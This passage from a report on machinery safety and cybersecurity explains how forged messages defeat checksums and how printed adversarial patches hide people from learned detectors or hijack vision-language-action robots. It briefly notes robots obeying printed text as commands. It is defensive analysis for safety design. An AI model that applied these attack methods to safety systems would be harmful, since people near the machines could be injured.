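A checksum of this kind is the remainder of a division. In a simplified example, the safety controller sends the drive a speed limit of 250 and appends the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 56. Interference turns the 250 into 251. The drive divides 251 by 97, gets a remainder of 57 instead of 56, and rejects the message. If interference scrambled both numbers completely, they would still match by chance about once in 97 times.

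Real protocols often use 32-bit checksums, which a random corruption passes with a probability of about 2⁻³², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) describes this as the conservative limit for a well-chosen formula. The OPC Foundation gives a slightly higher bound of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for its safety protocol's checksum. At that bound, one corrupted message per hour would lead to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors per hour, or 0.4% of the dangerous failures that performance level e allows.

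Now an attacker wants the drive to accept a limit of 2,000. Dividing 2,000 by 97 leaves a remainder of 60, so the attacker sends 2,000 and 60, and the drive accepts the message every time.

Mixing hidden addresses or counters into the checksum calculation will not stop someone who can alter messages in transit. Suppose both devices add a secret 31 before dividing. The genuine message, 250, then carries a remainder of 87, because 281 divided by 97 leaves 87. The attacker does not know the 31, but can see that 2,000 is 1,750 more than 250, and that 1,750 leaves a remainder of 4. The attacker adds 4 to 87 and sends 2,000 with a remainder of 91. The drive adds its secret, divides 2,031 by 97, gets a remainder of 91 and accepts the forgery. Real 32-bit checksums share this weakness, because the effect of a change on the checksum depends only on the change.

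In *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control* (2009), Åkerberg showed that an attacker could take control of safety devices that communicate through PROFIsafe, and proposed adding security modules to the protocol. Edition 4.1 of IEC 61784-3 (2024) sets no security requirements. It warns that all systems are exposed to unauthorised access at some point in their life, and refers readers to IEC 62443. A protocol certified under IEC 61784-3 may therefore detect interference very well but still accept every well-made forged message.

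#### What a secret key changes

A message authentication code lets the receiver detect messages that an attacker has changed. The sender computes the code from the message and a secret key, then attaches it. An attacker who changes the message without the key has no known way to find the new code except by guessing.

| Event | Chance that a 32-bit checksum accepts it | Chance that a 32-bit authentication code accepts it |
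|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | About 2⁻³² | About 2⁻³² |
| Forgery by someone who knows the method but has no key | 1 | About 2⁻³² per attempt |
| Genuine message recorded and sent again | 1, if the attacker also updates the running number | 1, unless the code also covers a running number or time |
| Forgery by someone who has the key | 1 | 1 |

How long guessing takes depends on how the receiver handles bad codes. If the machine stops at the first one, the attacker gets one guess per stop. If the receiver silently discards forgeries, an attacker who sends 200 a second would succeed after about 249 days on average. A 64-bit code raises that to nearly 3 billion years but adds four bytes to every message.

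In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) built a complete chain from a wireless safety device through a gateway to a controller, and measured it with several security settings. Adding a four-byte authentication code increased the average delay on the radio link from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds. At the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the extra 0.36 milliseconds adds about half a millimetre to the distance needed between a gate and the danger. The longer messages had a much greater effect on capacity, as each radio track could serve eight devices without a safety protocol, four with one, and only two once the code was added.

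Beuster and colleagues describe the draft EN 50742 as requiring cryptography in safety communication. But the draft's Approach A requires it for messages only at level 3, so a designer working at a lower level could keep four devices per track.

They also found that the choice of network affected delay more than encryption did. At the strongest setting, the longest delay was 9.8 milliseconds over a cable, 59 over a private 5G network and 77 over Wi-Fi. Designers have to plan for the longest delay, so replacing the cable with 5G would require moving the gate back by about 8 centimetres. Each set-up was tested for 10,000 cycles, probably less than ten minutes of traffic, so the tests may have missed rarer, longer delays.

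Keys also need managing. When a drive fails at night, the replacement needs the right key before the controller will accept it, and the electrician on shift may not have the authority to install it. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Cybersecurity in Industrial Communication Systems* describes ongoing tests of credentials, device replacement and software updates, with results planned by the end of 2026.

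Encryption can also invalidate the safety calculation. The usual formula assumes that interference flips each bit independently and with equal probability, but with some encryption methods, one flipped bit on the radio link becomes dozens of wrong bits after decryption. *Safety-Analyse für Security-geschützte Kommunikation* (Wieczorek and Schiller, 2020) points out that cryptography helps to detect random errors but changes the models behind the safety figures. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) concludes that a message may become secure while its safety rating is no longer guaranteed, and recommends designing for the worst case, in which every bit is as likely to be wrong as right. The straightforward solution is to keep both an authentication code against manipulation and a checksum against random errors, as does the protocol described in *Design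 and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024).

### Remote access and updates

The second design of the palletising cell already limits remote access with a key at the machine and personal logins. It is safer still if the router starts the connection instead of accepting one from outside, and if each login also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A gateway on the machine passes only what the job needs, such as diagnostic readings and changes to the ordinary program, and blocks access to the safety settings.

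The remote engineer also cannot see who is inside the fence. A person on site should therefore have sole control over whether the machine can move during the session, for instance through a switch at the gate.

Updates pass through the same gateway. The controller can store a new version in spare memory while production continues, check its signature, and install it only when the machine is at rest and somebody on site confirms. This confirmation matters most when an intruder has broken into the manufacturer's server, because one malicious update could otherwise be installed on every customer's machine in a night. The attacker has to get past many people instead, although a tired shift leader may press "confirm" without reading anything.

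The customer needs an on-site visit or a trained member of staff for each session, so a plant that runs unattended at night has to wait until morning for remote help.

### When the safe state becomes the target

A machine that stops whenever something looks wrong is easy for an attacker to stop. The OPC Foundation designed its safety protocol so that a safety function becomes practically unusable if the network produces more than one error in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on how reliable the function must be. At the strictest setting, an attacker who corrupts three messages a day could make the function unusable. Authentication alone does not prevent this, because a rejected message can also trigger a stop.

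One remedy is to put the authentication check beneath the safety protocol, so that the receiver discards forged messages before the safety protocol counts them as errors. Genuine messages still arrive, so the machine keeps running. An attacker who can cut the cable or jam the radio can still stop the machine, which is a good reason to run short safety links over wire.

Designers can also let the machine tolerate a few missing messages, but this can delay the stop. If a sensor sends a message every 50 milliseconds and the controller tolerates two losses, the stop may begin 100 milliseconds later. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in that time, so the fence has to move back by the same distance.

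#### Stops that injure people

The safe state of some machines is hard to define. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) proposes replacing forbidden commands with fail-safe ones, but acknowledges that some systems may have no fail-safe command and that a fail-safe may depend on devices an attacker has corrupted. It suggests alerting an operator as a fallback, which works only if the operator has enough time to respond and the display is still correct.

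For suspended loads, designers use parts that hold when power fails. A spring can keep a hoist's brake closed, so that the brake opens only while current flows. A vacuum gripper can have a valve and a reservoir that hold a flour sack for some minutes after the pump stops. Because the load is still hanging, the machine also needs a way to lower it by hand and a barrier that keeps people out from underneath.

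A vehicle may have to brake gently to avoid throwing off its load. Suppose an automatic truck carries a stack of goods 80 centimetres long in the direction of travel, with its centre of gravity 1.2 metres above the platform. The stack tips forward if the truck brakes harder than about 3.3 m/s² (9.81 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2). From a speed of 2 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² stops the truck in half a metre but throws the stack off. Braking at 2 m/s² keeps the stack upright but takes a metre, so the truck has to detect people from further away. The braking rate is therefore a safety setting, and an intruder who doubles it can cause an ordinary stop to injure someone.

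#### What happens after a stop

A forced stop can also be the first step of an attack. Staff respond by switching to maintenance mode, connecting a laptop and turning the key that allows program changes, which may give the attacker the access they need. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Safety Graph*, using a simulated chemical plant with a network of virtual machines. Their model contained a path to the critical failure only when it included the staff's safety response. Their planning software found this path, and they carried out each step on the test network. The plant was simulated and the attacker already had a foothold in the office network, so the result shows only that such a path can exist.

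The remedy is mostly to do things in the right order. Staff should disconnect the router before turning the key, compare the installed program with a trusted offline copy, and save the logs before reloading anything. These steps lengthen every unexplained stop, so a production manager will be tempted to skip them.

### Patches and the validated safety program

Before a machine leaves the factory, its manufacturer tests that each safety function does what the risk assessment requires. A security patch changes the tested software. On a machine with 40 safety functions and 15 minutes per test, repeating every test takes ten hours. Retesting after monthly patches would take 120 hours a year, which few customers will accept, but skipping a patch leaves a known flaw open.

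If logins, encryption and network software run on a separate module in front of the safety controller, the manufacturer can patch that module often and retest only its connection to the controller. The safety program itself rarely changes. The extra module costs money and may have flaws of its own, but a fault in it should at worst stop the machine.

When the flaw is in the safety controller, the response depends on whether an attacker can reach it. If the only route is a network port, the operator can disconnect the port or block the dangerous messages at a gateway until the next planned shutdown. This temporarily disables remote diagnosis but leaves the tested program unchanged. If an attacker can exploit the flaw through a connection the safety function needs, the machine may have to stay shut down until the manufacturer has tested the patch. The manufacturer may also have to wait for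 the controller's supplier, who may need a test body to examine the new version before release.

The manufacturer can cut some of the cost by automating the tests. A test rig with simulated sensors can run the logic of 40 functions overnight. It cannot show that the real contactor opens or that the real arm stops in time, so the manufacturer still needs to run a few tests on each machine.

### Locked accounts in an emergency

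Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker can therefore lock out every technician by entering wrong passwords for each account. The intruders at the Polish heating plant went further and set their own password on the controllers.

Nobody should need a login to make a machine safe, whether by pressing the emergency stop, opening a locked gate from the inside when trapped, or manually releasing a brake. The IEC 62443 series follows this principle. It requires that access controls not prevent essential functions from operating and that systems not lock the accounts those functions need. CENELEC refers to this principle in Approach B of its draft and counts a machine's safety functions as essential.

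Repair after the emergency is harder, because a technician may have to change a setting before the machine can move off somebody's arm. Increasing the delay between login attempts slows down an attacker without permanently locking out the owner. The system can also lock only remote logins and leave the panel at the machine available. Another option is an emergency account whose password is kept in a sealed envelope or a glass-fronted box. Anyone in the hall could use this account, so logging in to it should trigger an alarm, and it should not be able to change the safety program.

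Certificates can cause the same trouble without any attacker. If a sensor's certificate expires after ten years, other devices may reject its messages and the machine may stop when nobody has the tools to renew it. A warning months in advance is easy to provide. Beckmann and colleagues describe an encryption method for EtherCAT, still in development, that avoids certificates for this reason.

### Old components in new machines

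A manufacturer may build a machine in 2027 around a drive designed in 2010, because the drive is reliable and the engineers know it. The machine is still new, so its safety functions need the same protection as those of any other new machine.

*From Legacy to Resilience* (Gebhard, 2026) examines whether the security extensions that vendors have added to protocols originally meant for isolated networks are adequate and practical. An old drive often cannot use such an extension, because its processor lacks the capacity for cryptography or its maker no longer issues updates. The other option is to protect the drive from outside. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (ODVA, 2026), a joint guide by four industrial communication organisations, gives complete isolation and protection by a gateway as examples.

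A gateway uses the secure protocol to communicate with the network and the old one to communicate with the drive. It can reject commands from unauthenticated senders and refuse speeds above a fixed maximum. It cannot protect the cable between itself and the drive, where an inserted device could still change the commands, so the two should share a locked cabinet. If the drive has no speed limit of its own, a separate speed monitor can cut its power through two contactors. These additions may cost more than a new drive, especially once the manufacturer has to test and document them.

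Spare parts can reintroduce outdated software. The draft does not count replacing a controller module with an identical spare as an intervention, so the machine does not have to log it. A spare stored since 2027 may look identical but still contain a flaw that the manufacturer patched in 2029. The controller should check each module's software version at start-up and prevent outdated modules from running safety functions. The maintenance team then needs a way to update the spare before fitting it, preferably without relying on the machine's own network.

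## How can input alone make a learned component unsafe?

A learned component, such as a camera system trained to detect people, can give a dangerous output because of what is in front of its sensor. If someone walks up to a robot in a shirt with a print designed to fool the camera system, the system may not detect them. A robot that slows down only for people it has detected will then keep moving at full speed. The software is exactly what the manufacturer installed, so its signatures and checksums are correct.

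### A small change that alters the output

A person detector is a model f that takes an image x and gives an output f(x), which might be "person" or "no person". The computer stores the image as a list of numbers, one for each of three colours at every pixel, so a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 of them. An attacker looks for a change d, within a permitted size, such that f(x + d) differs from f(x). The changed image x + d is then an adversarial input. Without the size limit, replacing the picture with one of an empty hall would count as an attack, even though the detector would be right to report nobody.

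Researchers usually limit the change in one of two ways. Some allow a change to every pixel, provided each change is too small for people to notice. Others allow any change within a small area, which leads to the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that people can see but that does not stop them recognising the person behind it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses printed patches 24 centimetres square. Such a patch covers about 7% of the front view of someone 1.75 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide.

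### Why training leaves such inputs

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels on a large set of example images. The trained model then does well on average on images that resemble the examples. But the number of possible 640 by 640 images has almost three million digits, so any set of examples covers only a tiny fraction of them, and training does little to control the output for the rest.

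This explains why wrong outputs exist somewhere, but not why they lie so close to ordinary images. Part of the reason is that many tiny changes add up. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Suppose it has a million inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can lower each input by 1/255 (one step of brightness) where the weight is positive and raise it by the same amount where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000004, but together they lower it by 3.9. A score of 2.0, which a common formula converts to 88% confidence that a person is present, would fall to −1.9, or 13%.

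The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by about 0.004, a thousand times less. A manufacturer can therefore test a detector in dust, rain and poor light for months without finding the problem.

Real detectors are more complicated, but they consist largely of many layers of such sums, and small changes often affect them in nearly the same way. Researchers disagree about how much of the vulnerability this explains. Another explanation is that models rely on fragile patterns in images that do help to recognise people but that humans ignore.

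Unlike a change to one stored image, a printed patch has to work as the wearer turns and the light changes, despite printed colours that are never quite right. The attacker therefore looks for a single pattern that lowers the detector's confidence on average over many images of different people and settings.

### From a wrong output to a moving machine

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then drops every box below a threshold, typically around 0.5 according to Yan and colleagues. Suppose the palletising robot has a camera instead of a fence. The controller slows the arm if the detector reports a person within 3 metres, and stops it if the person is within 1 metre. An attacker can defeat this without taking control of the arm, by lowering the detector's confidence in the person from 0.9 to 0.4. The program then drops the person's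 box, so the list is empty, as it would be in an empty hall, and the robot continues at full speed.

A missing signal from a guard interlock stops the machine, but a missing detection from the camera lets it continue. Self-tests do not reveal this danger, because the camera delivers sharp images, the processor works and the model file is intact.

Designers often guard against occasional misses by having the system check several images in a row. If a detector misses a person by chance in one image out of a hundred, and the misses are independent, it will miss five in a row about once in ten billion images, or less than once in ten years at 30 images a second. But a shirt pattern that causes misses is in every image, so the misses are not independent and the calculation does not apply. A second camera running the same model adds little protection, for the same reason.

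An attacker can also make a detector report someone who is not there. That usually only slows or stops the machine, which is acceptable under point (a) of section 1.2.1 unless stopping is itself dangerous.

### Where the attacker acts, and which clause applies

What the attacker altered in the machine, if anything, determines whether the attack falls under section 1.1.9 (corruption) or only under point (a) of section 1.2.1 (external influences).

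| Where the attacker acts | Example | What changes in the machine | Section 1.1.9 | Section 1.2.1, point (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object in the scene | A printed pattern on a jacket | Nothing | No | Yes |
| A signal aimed at the sensor | Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | The measurement, while the signal lasts | Doubtful | Yes |
| The data channel | A device that alters images between camera and computer | Data | Yes | Yes |
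| The training data | Wrongly labelled images in a public collection | The model, before the sale | Doubtful, unless the machine learns after delivery | Arguable |
| An instruction to a robot | Text on a box that the robot treats as a command | Nothing | Usually no | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means only that point (a) covers that kind of attack. The manufacturer's duty still depends on the circumstances, the risks and whether the attempt was reasonably foreseeable.

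#### Objects in the scene

The image accurately records a person in a patterned jacket. A lawyer could argue that the jacket corrupts safety-critical data, but by that reasoning a person standing behind a pillar would corrupt it too. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) also distinguishes altering the image data from altering the scene, but for technical reasons. Changing pixel values requires hacking into the camera system, whereas a patch changes only the object in front of the camera.

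The draft of EN 50742 supports the same reading, because it defines corruption as a modification of machinery data. The scope published by DIN, the German standards body, covers software, data, and hardware that can transmit signals or data, so it doesn't include a jacket. IBF Solutions relates the standard to section 1.1.9, on corruption. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard fully and still have no accepted method for dealing with a printed pattern under point (a).

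Point (a) fits the case well. The pattern acts on the control system from outside, so it is an external influence. If somebody wore it to mislead the machine, wearing it was also a malicious attempt.

Point (c), under which errors in the control system logic must not lead to hazardous situations, may also apply. The detector's weakness has been there since training, much like a comparison that a programmer wrote backwards. If it counts as an error, the manufacturer cannot rely on the condition about circumstances and risks in point (a). The manufacturer would reply that missing some people is normal for a statistical model, and that point (c) refers to mistakes in a program. The wording allows both readings. The official guide does not yet settle the question. IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the editorial group had not fully approved the guide's text on AI-supported safety functions.

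If the camera is a protective device, other parts of Annex III apply whether or not anyone meant harm. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and they must prevent people from reaching parts that are moving.

#### Signals aimed at the sensor

Some attacks physically interfere with the sensor. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites Poltergeist, a 2021 attack that uses sound against cameras. Many cameras steady their images with small motion sensors, and sound at the right pitch disturbs these sensors. The camera then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture and causes errors in the model's output.

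A lidar measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light. Researchers working mainly on self-driving cars have sent their own pulses into lidars, adding points where nothing stood and removing points where something did. If a learned model detects people from the lidar's points, removing a person's points can make it miss that person, as a printed pattern can with a camera image.

Many automated trucks use a safety laser scanner that has no learned component and applies a fixed rule, such as stopping the truck when anything appears within 2 metres. A pattern on clothing cannot make it mistake a person for something else, although false pulses may still disturb its measurements.

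It is doubtful whether section 1.1.9 covers these attacks. Its rule on hardware concerns components that matter for "connection or access" to critical software, such as a service port. A camera sends images to the software but does not normally give anyone access to it. One could argue that the attacker corrupted the data, since a blurred image or a missing point no longer records the scene accurately. This argument is stronger here than for the jacket, but the data were already false when the sensor produced them, and nobody altered them afterwards.

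Point (a) covers both sound and laser light. Section 1.5.11, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also requires machines to be designed so that external radiation does not interfere with their operation, and does not mention malice. This applies to laser light, but sound is not radiation in the usual technical sense. The section could not sensibly cover printed patterns, because a camera needs light from outside to work.

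Section 1.2.5 adds that when someone works with a guard open or a protective device disabled, nobody should be able to set off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident. For example, a technician adjusting a robot must not be able to start it by waving a printed picture at the camera.

#### The data channel

An attacker who can alter images between the camera and the computer has the most freedom. The tiny changes to every pixel require this kind of access, since no print could reproduce them accurately. Images on their way to a safety function are critical data, so section 1.1.9 clearly applies, as does point (a). The measures for speed commands work here too. A message authentication code lets the computer reject an altered image, but it doesn't protect against a patterned jacket that the camera recorded correctly.

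#### The training data

Suppose an attacker adds photographs to a public image collection, and people wearing a certain badge in those photographs have no "person" label. A manufacturer trains a detector on the collection, and the detector finds people except when they wear the badge. The manufacturer signs the finished model, and the machine accepts it because the signature is valid.

Section 1.1.9 concerns the design of the machine, but this attack took place before the machine existed, when the attacker altered a collection of images on someone else's server. The manufacturer can argue that the machine's own software and data were never corrupted, and the draft standard's definition of corruption supports this. An assessor could object that the model is critical software and was already corrupted when it arrived. The case resembles a supplier's update that contains an intruder's code,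 which is difficult for a manufacturer to excuse. Point (c) probably applies more easily than point (a), because the model's response to the badge is now a fault in the logic.

If the machine keeps learning after delivery, the images it learns from are its own data, and section 1.1.9 covers them. Point (d) also forbids changing settings or rules during the learning phase in ways that could lead to hazardous situations.

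#### Instructions to a language-driven robot

Some robots accept instructions in ordinary language. An outsider can give such a robot a harmful instruction by speaking to it or by printing a sentence on a box that its camera will read. The robot may treat the printed sentence as an instruction from its owner. As with the Norwegian dam, the attacker gives the machine a command it can carry out, without altering any program.

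Section 1.1.9 covers a hostile instruction sent from a phone or server, because connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation, but it does not cover the box. Point (a) covers both routes. Under Section 1.2.3, a machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control device provided for that purpose, and a label on a box is not a control device. The section allows machines in automatic mode to start without intervention, but only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

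### Experiments on person detectors

Research on hiding people from cameras began with *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019). They designed patches to fool YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, and printed them on paper. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), the detector no longer found people who carried the patches.

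Later researchers moved the patterns onto clothing. *PBCAT* (2025) describes one team that repeated a pattern across whole garments so that it worked from all sides, and another that disguised the pattern as ordinary camouflage. *PBCAT* concludes that such an outfit can hide its wearer from state-of-the-art detectors.

The 2023 survey also describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that does not have to be worn. It makes a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch appears. In tests, patches developed on YOLO cut the detector's score from 65.70% to 0.02%. These patches were inserted into image files, so the result does not show that a poster on a factory wall would hide the people in front of it.

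Yan and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures. They pasted patches onto people in photographs from two public collections and tested eight detectors. Their score combines missed people and false alarms, and equals 100% when a detector gives the same results as it does without the patches. On the collection of pedestrian photographs, patches developed on the detector under attack reduced the score to between 0.89% and 28.40%. The score for YOLOv9, the newest model they tested, fell to 6.95%.

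An attacker who does not know which detector a machine uses needs a patch made for one detector to work on others, and in these tests it often did. The score stayed below 45% for every pairing of detectors, so the patches still hid many people, though fewer than when the attacker knew the detector. The 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, which Yan and colleagues reran for comparison, cut YOLOv9's score to 15.78%, although that detector came out five years after the method.

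Yan and colleagues then tested printed patches on volunteers in offices, corridors and places with complex backgrounds. The volunteers stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera and either faced it or turned 30 degrees to the left or right. There were 20 runs for each combination of distance and angle (180 in all). They report high success rates, which were highest at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera.

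Those distances matter for a robot arm without a fence. If the arm needs half a second to stop, the camera has to detect a walking person at least 0.8 metres away, which is well inside the tested range. An automated truck moving at 2 metres per second, with half a second to react and gentle braking at 2 m/s², needs about 2 metres to stop, so its detector has to find the person at a greater distance than Yan and colleagues tested. At 3 metres, the same patch looks half as wide as at 1.5 metres and covers a quarter as many pixels, so it may well fail to hide the person. A pattern that covers a whole garment would lose less of its effect with distance. A mobile robot's camera also sees the pattern from changing angles as it drives, which makes it harder to hide someone for the whole approach.

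*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows one person detector completely and hopes that the patch will also work on unknown ones. It tested the patches on a flat screen so that each run was repeatable. A screen shows colours more evenly than creased cloth, so these results probably overstate how well the patches would work on clothing.

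Replacing ordinary cameras with thermal ones may not solve the problem, because researchers have also studied adversarial examples for thermal images, for instance in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026).

Yan and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors, not safety components, and a machine builder might combine such a detector with other sensors. Their results are therefore good evidence that a learned person detector should not be the only protection a person has from a moving machine, but weaker evidence about any particular product.

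### Experiments on robots that act on what they see

In the newest robots, a learned vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written task, such as "put the bread in the basket", and outputs the arm's next movements. If an attacker misleads this model, separate safety functions that don't depend on the camera, such as a speed limit in the drive, can still protect people. But when the safety function is itself a learned person detector, people may have no other protection if an attacker misleads it.

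*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test on real hardware. OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model, controlled an industrial arm with a gripper, using images of the workspace from an overhead camera. The researchers mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, on a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. They ran two tasks, each 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. With the patch, successes fell from 36 to 6 on one task and from 29 to 4 on the other.

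The drop is far too large to be chance, but the robot also failed more than a quarter of its attempts when nobody was interfering. When a task failed, the arm might have picked up the wrong object or missed it, and most such failures would harm nobody.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested the same model family on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and separated the effect of a crafted patch from the effect of having any patch in view. Its measure appears to count every failed task, including those of an undisturbed robot.

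| Condition in simulation | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| Ordinary patch | 39.5% |
| Crafted patch, no access to the model | 79.3% or 86.0%, depending on the patch setting |
| Crafted patch, full access to the model | 100% |

Without access to the model, attackers using an earlier method reached 42.3% and 39.3% in the same two settings, about the same as with an ordinary patch. The newer method roughly doubled the failures.

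The researchers also tried their patch on a real Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the printed patch came into view, the arm performed an action they had chosen in advance and then stayed still. The arm resumed its task when they removed the patch and repeated the chosen action when they put it back. This control matters more for safety than a high failure rate, because an attacker could choose a movement that ends where somebody is standing. However, the demonstration covered only one task and gives no success rate for real hardware.

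Attackers without access to the model have succeeded on a real robot too. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), every run failed once the patch was in view, as did three trials with the patch in different positions. These qualitative trials were too few to give a reliable failure rate. According to the paper, attacks are harder on real robots than in simulation because real controllers smooth the arm's path and the mechanics absorb part of the error, so some wrong decisions have little effect.

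A single patch that works on many robots would save an attacker the most effort. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tests such patches, placed on objects that the robot handles. The researchers developed the patches using one robot model and tested them on five in four sets of tasks. They report strong effects on models the attack had no access to. If that result holds on real machines, a published patch would threaten robots from several manufacturers, and an attacker would need no knowledge of any of them.

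### Would anyone near a machine bother?

A manufacturer can argue that research on surveillance has little bearing on machines. Someone might wear a patterned jacket to avoid being noticed by a surveillance camera, but few people would wear one to hide from a robot's camera, because the wearer is usually the person the robot would hit.

The argument overlooks people who want the machine to keep running. If a robot slows down for six seconds whenever someone walks past, and this happens 200 times in a shift, it loses 20 minutes of work. A team paid by output then has a good reason to want the camera to miss them, the same motive as the dairy workers who tape down a guard switch. Covering the lens would be simpler, but a well-designed system detects a covered lens and stops. It has no such check for a patterned shirt. If Liu and colleagues' result carried over from image files to real rooms,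 a worker could even hide unwitting colleagues by pinning up a pattern in the camera's view.

Few workers could make a pattern themselves, but if someone published one that worked on many detectors, they could use that. Manufacturers have to consider this as foreseeable misuse, whether or not an employee counts as a third party. In an article on defeated safeguards, IBF Solutions lists point (a) alongside the general requirements for guards and protective devices, which fits the view that both can apply to tampering by staff.

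A person may deceive a machine's detector while trying to deceive a different camera. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that person detectors often guard restricted areas against trespassers. An intruder who wears a pattern to get past the security cameras at night may then walk in front of an automated truck whose detector has the same weakness, and the truck may run them over. Other people wear anti-surveillance clothing as a protest or as fashion.

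In public spaces, the person who places an adversarial pattern may not be the one in danger. Cleaning robots work in stations and shopping centres, where anyone can put a sticker on a pillar or a pattern on a bag. A teenager who does this to see how the robot reacts risks nothing, but a passer-by might get hurt. Strangers are much less of a threat in factories with a fence and a gate. A manufacturer who sells the same robot for both settings should assess it for use in public spaces.

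Ordinary patterns can cause failures even without an attacker. In the simulation in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an ordinary patch raised a robot arm's task failure rate by 16 percentage points. That result doesn't show how often a person detector would fail on people in patterned clothing. An accidental print is very unlikely to match a crafted pattern. Similarly, random changes moved the score in the simple model a thousand times less than chosen ones. The more realistic danger is an appearance that was rare in training, such as a costume, a large printed face on a shirt, or a worker carrying a sheet of reflective foil.

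In these cases it does not matter whether a malicious attempt was foreseeable, because point (a) also covers unintended external influences, such as a visitor's shirt. A manufacturer who tested a detector only on people in plain work clothes would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a visitor to wear something else.

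## Can resistance to adversarial input be guaranteed?

Resistance to adversarial input can be guaranteed only within narrow limits. Researchers can prove that a model's answer will not change for a defined set of input changes, but the proofs hold for only some images, and the changes they cover are mostly smaller than those a patterned jacket would make to an image. Other defences make attacks harder without proving anything. A manufacturer should therefore protect people with safety functions that still work when the learned component is wrong. That is difficult where only a camera can detect people.

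### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly computes the change to each training image that would most mislead the model, then adjusts the weights until the model gets the changed image right. Most of this work concerns faint changes to every pixel. RobustBench, a public ranking of such models, allows each colour value in large photographs to change by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255. *VanillaBench: The Hidden Accuracy Cost of Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares the ranked models with ordinary models of the same design. The cost it refers to is lower accuracy on ordinary images, which for a person detector can mean missing more people even when nobody is attacking.

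Printed patterns need a different kind of training. The method in *PBCAT* places a patch at random on each person in a training image, divides it into squares and keeps the half of the squares that most affect the detector's output. It then adds a faint change to the whole image. A detector trained this way reached an average precision of 60.2% against one kind of adversarial clothing and 56.4% against another. Average precision runs from 0 to 100%, and is higher when a detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms. These results were well ahead of earlier defences, but too poor for an interlock.

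The method also can't simply be scaled up to cover a whole jacket. When the researchers doubled the size of the training patches, the detector became much weaker against various attacks. They suspect that a large patch hides so much of the person that the model has little left to learn from.

### Filters and alarms

Input filtering removes a suspicious area before the detector processes the image. Simple filters look for unusually busy texture, while others use a second model trained to recognise adversarial patches. Anomaly detection looks for anything that differs from ordinary images, often using a generative model trained on them.

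*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, using 94 types of patch made for 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision on people was about 31%. The best defence overall, an anomaly-based method called NutNet, raised this to about 77% and took 71 milliseconds per image. A filter called PAD scored almost the same but took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a person to walk 48 metres.

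An attacker will choose a better-than-average patch, however, and NutNet scored about 56% against the most effective patch on the weakest detector. Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, are particularly hard to filter. In tests with printed patches, the defences did worst when the wearer was turned less than about 30 degrees from the camera, as someone walking towards a robot usually is. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a newer filter that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reportedly outperforms NutNet and several other defences against patches that hide people.

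Alarms suit machines better than filters do, because a machine can stop when an alarm detects a possible attack, without having to determine what the original image showed. But at 30 images a second, an alarm that goes off falsely once in 100,000 images stops the machine about every 56 minutes, and staff will soon look for a way to turn the alarm off.

A model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it has failed. Classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

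### Why the attacker must know the defence

Many defences looked strong because their developers had tested them only with attacks designed for undefended models. An attack program usually calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would lower the detector's confidence. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero, and the attack fails because the program can't tell which way to change each pixel. However, the images that fool the detector still exist.

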